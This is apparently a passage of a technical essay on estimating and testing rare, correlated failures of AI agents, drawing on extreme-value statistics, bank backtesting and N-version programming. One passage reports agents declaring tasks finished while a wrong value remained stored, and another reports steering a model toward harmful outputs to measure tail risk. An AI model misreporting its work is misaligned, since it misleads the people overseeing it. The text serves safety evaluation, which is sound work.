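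Measuring p by ordinary sampling is expensive when harmful responses are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this unsafe version, and give each harmful response x the weight

$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{q_{\text{unsafe}}(x)},$$

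the ratio of its probabilities under the original and unsafe models. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the original model's chance of a harmful response. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change a query's risk. Rewording one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They forecast the probability that the highest risk among $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ as $1-F(\tau)^n$, where $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the evaluation queries were not independent samples of new requests. The researchers had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting queries to the evaluation set,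 so nearly every request probably had versions on both sides of the split.

Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to conversations by multiplying the weights from successive turns. Each weight depends on the whole conversation so far, so the method would not assume independent steps. But the product could vary widely between long runs. If the logarithm of the weight varied independently at each step with a standard deviation of 0.2, after 200 steps about 3,000 sampled runs would provide as much information as one ordinary run.

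### What a missed forecast can reveal

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses three sources of error in the Gumbel-tail method. The first is noise, which remains even if a straight line is the right model for the tail. The second arises if the tail curves away from that line. The third arises if the test set happens to lack a rare but risky kind of input that later appears in use, which makes the forecast too low.

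For all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one sample for a small Qwen3 model, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Such consistent errors are hard to attribute to chance and suggest that the assumed tail is wrong or that the test prompts are unrepresentative. Either problem can arise even when the prompts are independent.

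Schwarzer and Niekum also built an agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. Only 0.15% of the grid layouts contain traps, so a test set of 96 layouts has no traps about 87% of the time. A later set of 1,920 includes at least one layout with traps about 94% of the time. A forecast from the test set is therefore usually too low, even though the researchers draw every layout independently from the same distribution.

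A proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fit the forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model guards a password, and by a factor of 14 on the grid. Ordinary training for higher reward did about as well on the grid, cutting the error by a factor of 15. Training for accurate forecasts can also make the model less safe. In one version without a safeguard against raising the risk scores, forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from 11% to over 50%.

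A single miss is evidence against the forecast only if it is large. In the example where the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 4.6%, the true maximum would exceed 20% by chance about one time in twenty, even if the analyst knew the line exactly. Fitting the line to ten points adds uncertainty, so larger misses can also happen by chance.

The timing of bad runs and the kinds of task involved can help explain why a forecast was wrong. Suppose an operator forecasts that five of the next 100,000 runs will exceed some loss, and fifteen do. If the fifteen are scattered across the whole period and many kinds of task, the estimated tail was probably too light. If they all involve one kind of task, the earlier sample may have contained too few tasks of that kind. If they all occur within an hour on unrelated tasks, the operator should look for something those runs shared, such as a server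 or a software release.

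## Testing whether the assumed model could have produced the worst runs

Few operators have a forecast to check. More often, they notice one very bad run and ask whether their assumed model of the agent could have produced it. They can test this by computing a p-value, the probability that the model would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The correct p-value depends on how the operator found the run, and even a very small p-value doesn't show which of the model's assumptions is wrong.

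### The worst of 1,000 runs

If the 200-step agent's steps fail independently 1% of the time, one particular run has a 1 in 25,000 chance of ten or more failed steps. But an operator who picks out the worst of 1,000 runs should compare it with the worst run that the model would produce in 1,000 attempts. If q is the chance for a single run, the chance that at least one of n independent runs is that bad is

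$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Failed steps | Chance for one run picked in advance | Chance that the worst of 1,000 runs is at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1 in 990 | 64% |
| 9 or more | 1 in 4,700 | 19% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 25,000 | 4% |
| 11 or more | 1 in 145,000 | 0.7% |
| 12 or more | 1 in 930,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 or more | 1 in 35 trillion | 3 in 100 billion |

One ten-failure run among 1,000 therefore has a p-value of about 4%, just under the conventional 5% threshold. The probability of two or more such runs would be about 0.08%.

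Measuring the surprise in standard deviations would exaggerate it, because a count that averages two has a much longer upper tail than a normal curve. The failure count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so ten failures is 5.7 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, a result at least that high has a probability of about 7 in a billion, which is roughly 6,000 times too low.

### Runs that attract attention because they are bad

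The n in the formula should count every run in which the operator would have noticed a disaster. An operator who watches fifty such agents for 1,000 runs each has an 87% chance of seeing at least one ten-failure run, even if the model is right for every agent.

Looking at many severity scores has a similar effect. If an investigator examines twenty unrelated scores, the chance that at least one looks as surprising as the ten-failure run is 55%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of scores. With twenty scores, the limit for each p-value becomes 0.25%, and the worst of 1,000 runs must have twelve failures instead of ten to fall below it. The correction is also valid for related scores, although it is then stricter than necessary.

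A disaster may also decide when the analysis takes place. Suppose the operator starts one as soon as the first ten-failure run appears, at run N. The p-value is still valid, because the chance that the first such run arrives within n runs equals the chance that n runs contain at least one. But the natural estimate of how often such runs occur, 1/N, is now biased. Its average is

$$\frac{q\,\ln(1/q)}{1-q},$$

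which is about ten times too high when q is 1 in 25,000. The median estimate is only 1.4 times too high. The average is so much worse because a disaster that happens to come very early gives an enormous estimate.

*Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) studies this problem in flood protection, where a large flood often prompts a new analysis. In December 2015, the river Lune in northern England reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest flow on record for any British river. The data up to 2014 implied that a flood this large would happen less than once in 1,000 years. With the 2015 flood included, the same method implied about once in 200 years.

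Leaving out the flood that prompted the analysis also biases the estimates. Barlow and colleagues derive the bias exactly for exponentially distributed data. In that case, if the analysis is run when a value first exceeds the true 200-year level, the estimated return levels are on average 12% too high with that value included and 3% too low without it. They propose calculating the likelihood of each value given which side of the stopping threshold it fell on. This removes nearly all the bias in the exponential case but discards some information about how often large values occur.

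If an operator can run the agent again, it is simpler to use the bad run only to choose what to test, then test it on new runs. If 5% of runs have a broken tool that causes ten or more failures, 60 new runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such run. If only one run in 1,000 is that bad, the operator needs about 3,000 new runs for the same chance.

### Failure rates estimated from the same runs

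So far, the 1% failure rate has come from outside the data, but the operator often has to estimate it from the runs being tested. Including the bad run raises the estimate and makes that run look less surprising. The effect is small with 1,000 runs, because each run contributes only 200 of the 200,000 steps. But suppose there are only 20 runs, and one has ten failures while the other nineteen have 38 in total. The estimated rate is 48 out of 4,000, or 1.2%. At a rate of 1%, the chance that the worst of 20 runs has ten or more failures is 0.08%, but at 1.2% it is 0.35%.

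A parametric bootstrap is a general way to account for fitted parameters. The analyst fits the model to the data, simulates thousands of data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and recalculates the test statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated sets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. Refitting matters because the analyst also fitted the model to the real data. With 999 simulated sets, the method can't give a p-value below about 1 in 1,000, so very small p-values require many simulations.

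Failure counts can also be tested with an exact method that doesn't require knowing the failure rate. If all steps are independent and equally risky, the 48 failures are equally likely to fall on any 48 of the 4,000 steps. The chance that at least one run has ten or more failures is then 0.19%.

### Weighing a single bad run with Bayes' rule

A p-value of 4% does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the run was bad luck. To calculate that chance, the investigator also needs an alternative explanation and a judgement of how plausible it was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines them:

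$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{alternative})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{independence})}.$$

If a model predicts an average of $\lambda$ runs with ten or more failures among 1,000, the probability of observing exactly one is approximately $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$.

| Model | Ten-failure runs predicted in 1,000 | Probability of exactly one | Odds compared with independence |
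|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps at 1% | 0.04 | 3.9% | 1 to 1 |
| Sticky errors (ratio of 12) | 0.3 | 22% | 6 to 1 in favour |
| Best-suited shared cause | 1 | 37% | 10 to 1 in favour |
| More frequent shared cause | 5 | 3.4% | about even |
| Two-group example | 50 | below 1 in $10^{20}$ | overwhelmingly against |

This evidence can favor an alternative over independence by at most about 10 to 1, because $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ is highest when $\lambda$ is 1. A ratio of 10 to 1 would raise the investigator's probability of a shared cause from 50% to about 90%, or from 10% to about 50%.

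These odds overstate the evidence for a shared cause, because we chose the cause's frequency after seeing the data. An investigator who had no idea of the frequency might have spread their belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 run in 25,000 to 1 in 20. With that prior, the same run favours a shared cause by only 3.5 to 1.

The two-group example, in which 5% of runs have a high failure rate, fits the data far worse than independence does. It can account for the bad run, but it predicts about 50 such runs, and only one of the 1,000 runs was bad. An investigator who blames a broken tool therefore also has to explain why the other 999 runs went well.

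The evidence grows quickly with more or worse disasters. Two ten-failure runs favour the best-suited alternative by about 350 to 1, and one run with twenty failures favours it by more than ten billion to 1.

### The 25-standard-deviation losses of 2007

In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, announced that one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in the market. Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. But Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that if daily losses follow a normal distribution, a loss 25 standard deviations above the average should occur once in about $10^{135}$ years.

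Dowd and colleagues concede that bad luck is always possible, but say that here it "strains credibility". Their probability for two such days in a row is 10,000 times too high because they square a percentage as if it were a probability, but this error doesn't change the conclusion. Correcting for the number of banks, funds or days that people were watching could not make the normal model plausible either.

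Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies it to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what at least two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event. A normal distribution gives a 10-standard-deviation loss a probability of about 1 in $10^{23}$, while a heavy-tailed alternative of the same scale gives it 1 in 203. Even someone who gave the heavy-tailed model a 1 in 10 billion chance before the loss should favour it by about 65 billion to 1 after it.

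A heavy-tailed distribution could make a single 25-standard-deviation daily loss believable, although Dowd and colleagues dismiss this defence of the banks in a footnote, arguing that the probability would still be absurdly small. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is often used for market returns, such a loss has a probability of about 1 in 520,000, or once in 2,000 years of trading. Heavy tails can't easily explain several such days in a row, since three independent ones would have a probability below 1 in $10^{17}$. Either the days were dependent or the banks' estimate of the standard deviation was far too low. The losses show that the assumptions of a normal curve, independent days and the banks' standard deviation can't all be right, and more than one may be wrong.

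### Tests that compare the whole tail

Goodness-of-fit tests use all the runs instead of only the worst. Let $F(x)$ be the model's predicted share of runs scoring at most $x$, and let $F_n(x)$ be the observed share among $n$ runs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the model at the 5% level if the largest gap between $F$ and $F_n$ exceeds $1.358/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.043 for 1,000 runs.

This test is weak in the extreme tail, where disasters occur. Five extra runs there change the observed share by only 0.005, and a gap of 0.043 would require 43. Yet under independence, even five ten-failure runs in 1,000 have a probability of only about 1 in a billion. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Chicheportiche and Bouchaud, 2012) explains that the observed share and the model's share must both start at 0 and end at 1, so the gap between them has little room to vary near either end.

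To fix this, they divide each gap by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$. The 5% limit for the largest weighted gap is 3.44 for 1,000 runs and 3.65 for a million. The 200-step agent should have eight or more failures in about one run in 1,000. If five disastrous runs raise that to six in 1,000, the weighted gap is 5.0, well above the limit of 3.44.

The Anderson-Darling test uses the same idea but adds up the squared gaps across the whole distribution:

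$$A^2=n\int\frac{(F_n-F)^2}{F(1-F)}\,dF.$$

The denominator is small at both ends of the distribution, so gaps there count for more. An investigator who cares only about disasters can replace it with $1-F$, which gives extra weight only to the upper tail. Hoffmann and Börner (2018), in *The risk function of the goodness-of-fit tests for tail models*, calculate that when the model is right, the statistic averages 1 in the standard version and 1/2 in the upper-tail version. The average is infinite with the stronger weight $1/(1-F)^2$, so they recommend $1/(1-F)$ instead.

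*Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) re-examined the model behind FRStat, a program for comparing fingerprints. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test lacked the power to detect the model's poor fit in the tails, but the Anderson-Darling test clearly rejected the model.

But even the Anderson-Darling test hardly reacts to one terrible run. If k out of n runs have scores that the model gives a tiny probability q, and the rest fit well, they add approximately

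$$\frac{k^2}{n}\left[\ln\frac{1}{q}-1\right]$$

to the statistic. With n = 1,000 and q at 1 in 25,000, a single such run adds 0.01. The 5% limit is about 2.5, and it takes roughly a dozen such runs to reach it. The test on the maximum is much better at detecting one or two disasters, while the Anderson-Darling test is useful when the whole upper tail is somewhat too heavy.

The limits also change when the analyst fits the curve to the same data, because fitting pulls the curve towards the observations. For an exponential distribution, the 5% limit for the Anderson-Darling statistic falls from 2.5 to about 1.3 when the mean is estimated. An analyst who uses the higher limit will rarely reject a bad model. Vartan Choulakian and Michael Stephens published limits for the generalized Pareto distribution used in extreme value analysis, which depend only on the estimated tail shape.

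Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, extended these tables by simulating two million data sets for each of a range of tail shapes. In their simulations, the Anderson-Darling test was the most powerful of the four they compared in the vast majority of cases. They apply it to a series of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the curve fits. Testing many thresholds again raises the risk of false alarms, so they adapt a rule designed for ordered series of tests. That rule assumes the tests are independent, but tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) notes that the procedure therefore has no theoretical guarantee, although its error rates in simulations were close to the intended rates.

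If a test rejects the Pareto curve fitted to an agent's losses, the only problem may be that the threshold is too low. A good fit does not show whether the agent's steps are independent.

### Overdispersion tests

Dependence usually affects many ordinary runs as well as the worst, so the spread of all the failure counts is often more informative than the maximum. Let $K_i$ be the number of failed steps in run i, $\bar K$ the average and $\hat p$ the estimated failure rate. The dispersion ratio compares the observed variance with the binomial variance:

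$$D=\frac{\sum_i (K_i-\bar K)^2}{(n-1)\,N\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

Under independence, D is close to 1, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$. For 1,000 runs the standard error is 0.045, so a value of D above 1.07 is significant at the 5% level. In the two-group example, D is about 10.5.

The sticky errors described earlier raise the variance by 22%, which would put D about five standard errors above 1. They would produce a ten-failure run in only about a quarter of samples of this size, so the test on the maximum would usually miss them. But one ten-failure run adds only 0.03 to D, less than one standard error, so a rare accident in otherwise uniform runs is easier to find by looking at the worst run.

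To go further, the analyst can fit a beta-binomial distribution, in which each run has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives, the average rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the intraclass correlation is

$$r=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

For an average of 1% and an r of 0.05, $\alpha$ is 0.19 and $\beta$ is 18.81. A likelihood-ratio test compares this model with the binomial using twice the difference in their log-likelihoods. Since r can't be negative here, the tested value of zero is at the edge of the possible range, which lowers the 5% critical value from the usual 3.84 to 2.71.

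A beta-binomial model can fit far better than a binomial and still be wrong. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), several language models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. A chi-squared test, which sums the scaled squared differences between observed and predicted counts, gave about 613,000 for the binomial and 768 for the beta-binomial. Any value above 6 rejects the beta-binomial at the 5% level, so it failed too. The votes were clearly not independent draws with one fixed probability, but the test could not show whether the extra variation came from the packages, the models or an interaction between them.

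### Tests of bank risk models

Banks face a similar problem with their risk models, which calculate a value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only a small share of trading days, such as 1%. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. We can apply the tests of these models to an agent by treating each run as a trading day.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced a standard test for too many exceptions. If a model predicts exceptions with probability p, and x of T days are exceptions, the test statistic is

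$$LR=-2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{x}}{(1-x/T)^{T-x}\,(x/T)^{x}}.$$

If the model is right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For one ten-failure run in 1,000, the statistic is 4.5 and the p-value is 3.4%, close to the exact 3.9%. The fraction compares the assumed rate with the best-fitting one, so the statistic is twice the logarithm of the 10 to 1 odds in the Bayes calculation. So a result can be significant at the 5% level and still be fairly weak evidence.

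Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, addressed the case in which the number of exceptions is right but they come in clusters. The test treats the record as a two-state Markov chain and compares the rate of exceptions after an ordinary day, $\pi_{01}$, with the rate after another exception, $\pi_{11}$. If $n_{ij}$ counts the moves from state i to state j, where 1 means an exception, and $\pi$ is the overall rate, then

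$$LR=-2\ln\frac{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{n_{01}+n_{11}}}{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{n_{11}}}.$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 consecutive runs exceed some loss. If the runs are independent, we would expect about 0.4 cases in which one such run directly follows another. Two cases give a statistic of 3.5, just below the limit of 3.84, and three give 7.6. An operator can thus detect clustering from a few adjacent pairs, provided the runs are in chronological order.

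The test can indicate dependence when exceptions merely follow a regular timetable. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, showed that it is unsuitable when volatility rises and falls at regular times of day. The test also compares only neighbouring days, so other tests use the time between exceptions. Małecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation in VaR failures*, studies one of these and finds that, as with the beta-binomial, the value being tested lies at the edge of the possible range.

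Regulators use a simpler rule. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, illustrates it with 200 trading days and a 1% exception rate, so two exceptions are expected, as with the 200-step agent. The actual rule uses 250 days. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The following chances come from the error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

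| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (model is right) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green result. No single cut-off avoids both false alarms and missed problems, so the Committee created an amber zone. In that zone, a multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rises gradually from 1.70 to 1.92, compared with 1.50 in the green zone and 2.00 in the red. An operator could copy this graded response by reviewing an agent more closely after a doubtful result and suspending it only after a very clearly bad one.

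The Basel Committee calls independence between days the "primary assumption" of the rule. If exceptions occurred on 1% of days on average but clustered as in the two-group example, a bank would enter the red zone in about 5% of years instead of 0.03%. A red result would then correctly show that the assumed model was wrong, but a regulator would be mistaken to conclude that the average rate was too high.

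### Telling a hard task from a bad run

None of these tests can distinguish a shared cause within a run from a hard task with independent steps. In the earlier mixture, one task in ten has a failure rate of 5.5% at every step and the rest have 0.5%. If all tasks were instead equally difficult, but an accident such as a broken tool raised the rate from 0.5% to 5.5% throughout one run in ten, the failure counts would have exactly the same distribution. If each task is run only once, collecting more of these counts cannot separate the two explanations.

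Running the same task again can help distinguish a hard task from an accident, because difficulty recurs and an accident usually doesn't. Suppose a task has produced a run with ten failures. If the task is hard, each repeat has a 67% chance of ten or more failures. If an accident caused the failures, the chance is about 7%. The operator could run the task five more times and call it hard if at least two repeats have ten or more failures. This rule would miss 4.6% of hard tasks and lead the operator to call a task hard after 3.9% of accidents.

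Two repeats are enough if the operator lowers the threshold to five failures. A run has at least five failures 99% of the time if the task is hard, and 10% of the time if accidents are the cause. If the operator calls the task hard only when both repeats reach the threshold, they will miss a hard task 2.6% of the time and mistake accidents for a hard task 1.0% of the time. The original run can't count as a repeat because the operator chose the task based on its result.

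The repeats should start from a clean environment, on different days and preferably on different machines. Otherwise a tool that stays broken will make the task look hard. Repeats show whether a failure comes with the task, but not why. The cause could be the task's difficulty or something more specific, such as an instruction that leads the agent to the same false belief each time.

Existing repeat experiments suggest that difficulty often accounts for much of the variation in success. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The intraclass correlation between runs of the same question, which is different from the correlation between steps of one run used so far, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Differences between questions therefore accounted for 30%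 to 77% of the variance in success. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found typical intraclass correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 for code-writing models, which solved most problems either nearly always or almost never.

The correlation also indicates how many repeats it takes to rank tasks by difficulty. According to a formula in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which uses it to compare agent configurations, the average of n runs has a reliability of

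$$\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r},$$

where r is the correlation between runs of the same task. To reach a reliability of 0.8, an operator needs two runs per task if r is 0.77 but ten if it is 0.30.

*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) offers a more direct check. Its statistical models gave each software issue its own level of difficulty. The issues differed greatly in difficulty, but the dispersion ratio never exceeded 1.05 once the models included these differences. Difficulty and the other variables in the models accounted for nearly all the overdispersion. However, these experiments all concern whether runs passed, so they provide little evidence about the severity of the worst runs.

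Repeats cannot replace new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that if M tasks have success rates with variance $\tau^2$, and the operator runs each task N times, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{w}{NM},$$

where w is the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 0.025. The tests on the maximum can go wrong in the same way. If 1,000 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, one hard task may produce several of the worst runs, and these do not count as separate surprises.

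Repeating a single task also lets the operator test whether its steps are independent, because difficulty no longer varies between runs. If a hard task has independent steps that all fail at 5.5%, its failure count should have the binomial variance of 10.4. A significantly larger variance would mean that something else differs between the runs or that one error makes later errors more likely. The operator needs about 26 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the variance, many more than it takes to identify the task as hard.

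## Experiments that change what steps or agents share

Repeating a task can show that its steps are dependent, but not why. To find out, researchers can change one thing that the steps or agents share, keep everything else the same, and see whether failures still occur together. If joint failures fall by more than the separate failure rates would explain, that thing was a source of the dependence. Records of bad runs can only suggest a source, because the possible causes occur together in ordinary use. A hard task tends to be long and to leave many errors in the agent's history, so observation alone can't show which of these makes failures occur together.

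### Independently written programs

The classic experiment used human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a voting system uses the majority output. Engineers had assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this on 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine.

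All the students worked from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

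If version i fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and failures are independent, the chances that no version or exactly one version fails on a given input are

$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=P_0\sum_i\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The chance that two or more fail is $P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$. If K of the n inputs make two or more versions fail, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}.$$

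If failures were independent, the measured failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, which gives a z of about 100, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 704 |
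| Eight | less than one trillionth | 2 |

The excess is greatest for the most extreme outcomes. Exactly two versions failed on about four times as many inputs as expected, while three or more failed on about 1,500 times as many as expected.

Communication between students is unlikely to explain the common faults, since they involved programs from both universities. Some mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This made one of their programs fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. But a shared mistake need not cause many joint failures. The cosine fault made each of the four programs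 fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students criticised the experiment. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow really different solutions. They also said that their own later experiment had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the later experiment had not tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but faults that look unrelated can also make programs fail on the same inputs. Their best evidence was a NASA-led study in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part. Its 20 programs were written by a process closely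 related to the critics' own, and its results also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had never called voting useless, only less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not thought the specification was at fault.

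| | Average failures per million, one program | Three programs voting, expected under independence | Three programs voting, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 702 | 1.1 | 40 |
| AI agents | 387 | 0.3 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but much less than it would have if failures were independent. In the experiment with AI agents, 68% of the possible groups of three programs never failed. The other groups failed on about 416 inputs each, almost all of the 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed together. This is roughly what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault. Using different languages and agent systems did not prevent programs from failing together.

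### Errors in a model's own history

The same approach can show whether an agent's earlier errors cause later ones. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an earlier error forward did not count as a new error.

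When every answer in the history is correct, any drop in accuracy between the first turn and the hundredth must come from the length of the conversation. Small models got worse for this reason, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

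Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them focus on solving the task instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that answer directly, but asking them to check their answers did not fully prevent it.

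Whether self-conditioning can produce extreme runs depends on its strength. Suppose the failure rate at each step is $a+bs$, where s is the share of earlier steps that failed. Then b is the difference between the failure rate after an entirely wrong history and the rate after an entirely correct one. In a long run with b below one half, the variance of the failure count is the independent-step variance multiplied by

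$$\frac{1}{1-2b}.$$

When b is 0.25, the variance doubles. When b is above 0.5, the variance multiplier keeps growing with the length of the run, because early errors keep affecting the run until it ends. The multiplier also grows with run length when a cause is shared by the whole run.

One wrong value can also spoil the rest of a run without causing any new mistakes. In an experiment from *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a counter for 200 steps, and the researchers added 10 to its value once, around step 100. The error persisted to the end in all 20 runs. In another 20 runs, the model received a reminder of the true value at every step and recovered within two steps. The persistence is unsurprising because the instructions told the model to carry the previous value forward. A grader who compares the counter with its true value at each step would record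 about 100 wrong steps, while one who checks only whether each update follows correctly from the previous value would record none after the change.

An agent's errors can also remain in files and databases, where cleaning the conversation does not remove them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the error in the conversation history from the stored one. They froze tasks at 319 points after an agent had stored a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same state, but with four versions of the history. The researchers measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were correct at the end.

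| History given to the new model | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original | 50% |
| Altered to show that the agent had stored the correct value | 44% |
| Original plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |

Hiding the error made recovery less likely, perhaps because the history then made this part of the work look finished. This suggests that seeing the error was not the main problem. These results do not contradict the self-conditioning experiment, which had no outside state for an error to damage. The new models were also continuing other models' work, so they were not reacting to their own mistakes.

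In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both a database and the message reporting whether a change to it had succeeded. When the change had not taken place, reporting success instead of failure cut the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When it had taken place, reporting success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. A false message can therefore act as a shared cause for all the steps that rely on it. Such mismatches also arise when no one introduces them deliberately. The agent declared the work finished in 1,074 of the earlier runs that supplied the frozen tasks, and in 393 of these a wrong value was still stored that the agent's own record confirmed as set.

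### Agents that share a model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, studied dependence between agents by changing which model they used. In each of the main experiment's 18,000 missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, one agent handed its output to a second, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

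| Second agent's model | Both fail, expected under independence | Both fail, observed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 14.6% | 36.3% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 19.9% | 38.2% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 14.0% | 33.1% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. A value of 1 means the agents fail independently. The rate of joint failure is misleading here because it also rises when one agent fails more often. It was highest with Ministral, which failed in 51% of missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered in advance also fell significantly between the first and last rows.

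Using a different model therefore reduced the dependence. Changing the vendor as well made no clear difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would. They tested only one substitute from each vendor, so this result is weak evidence about vendors in general.

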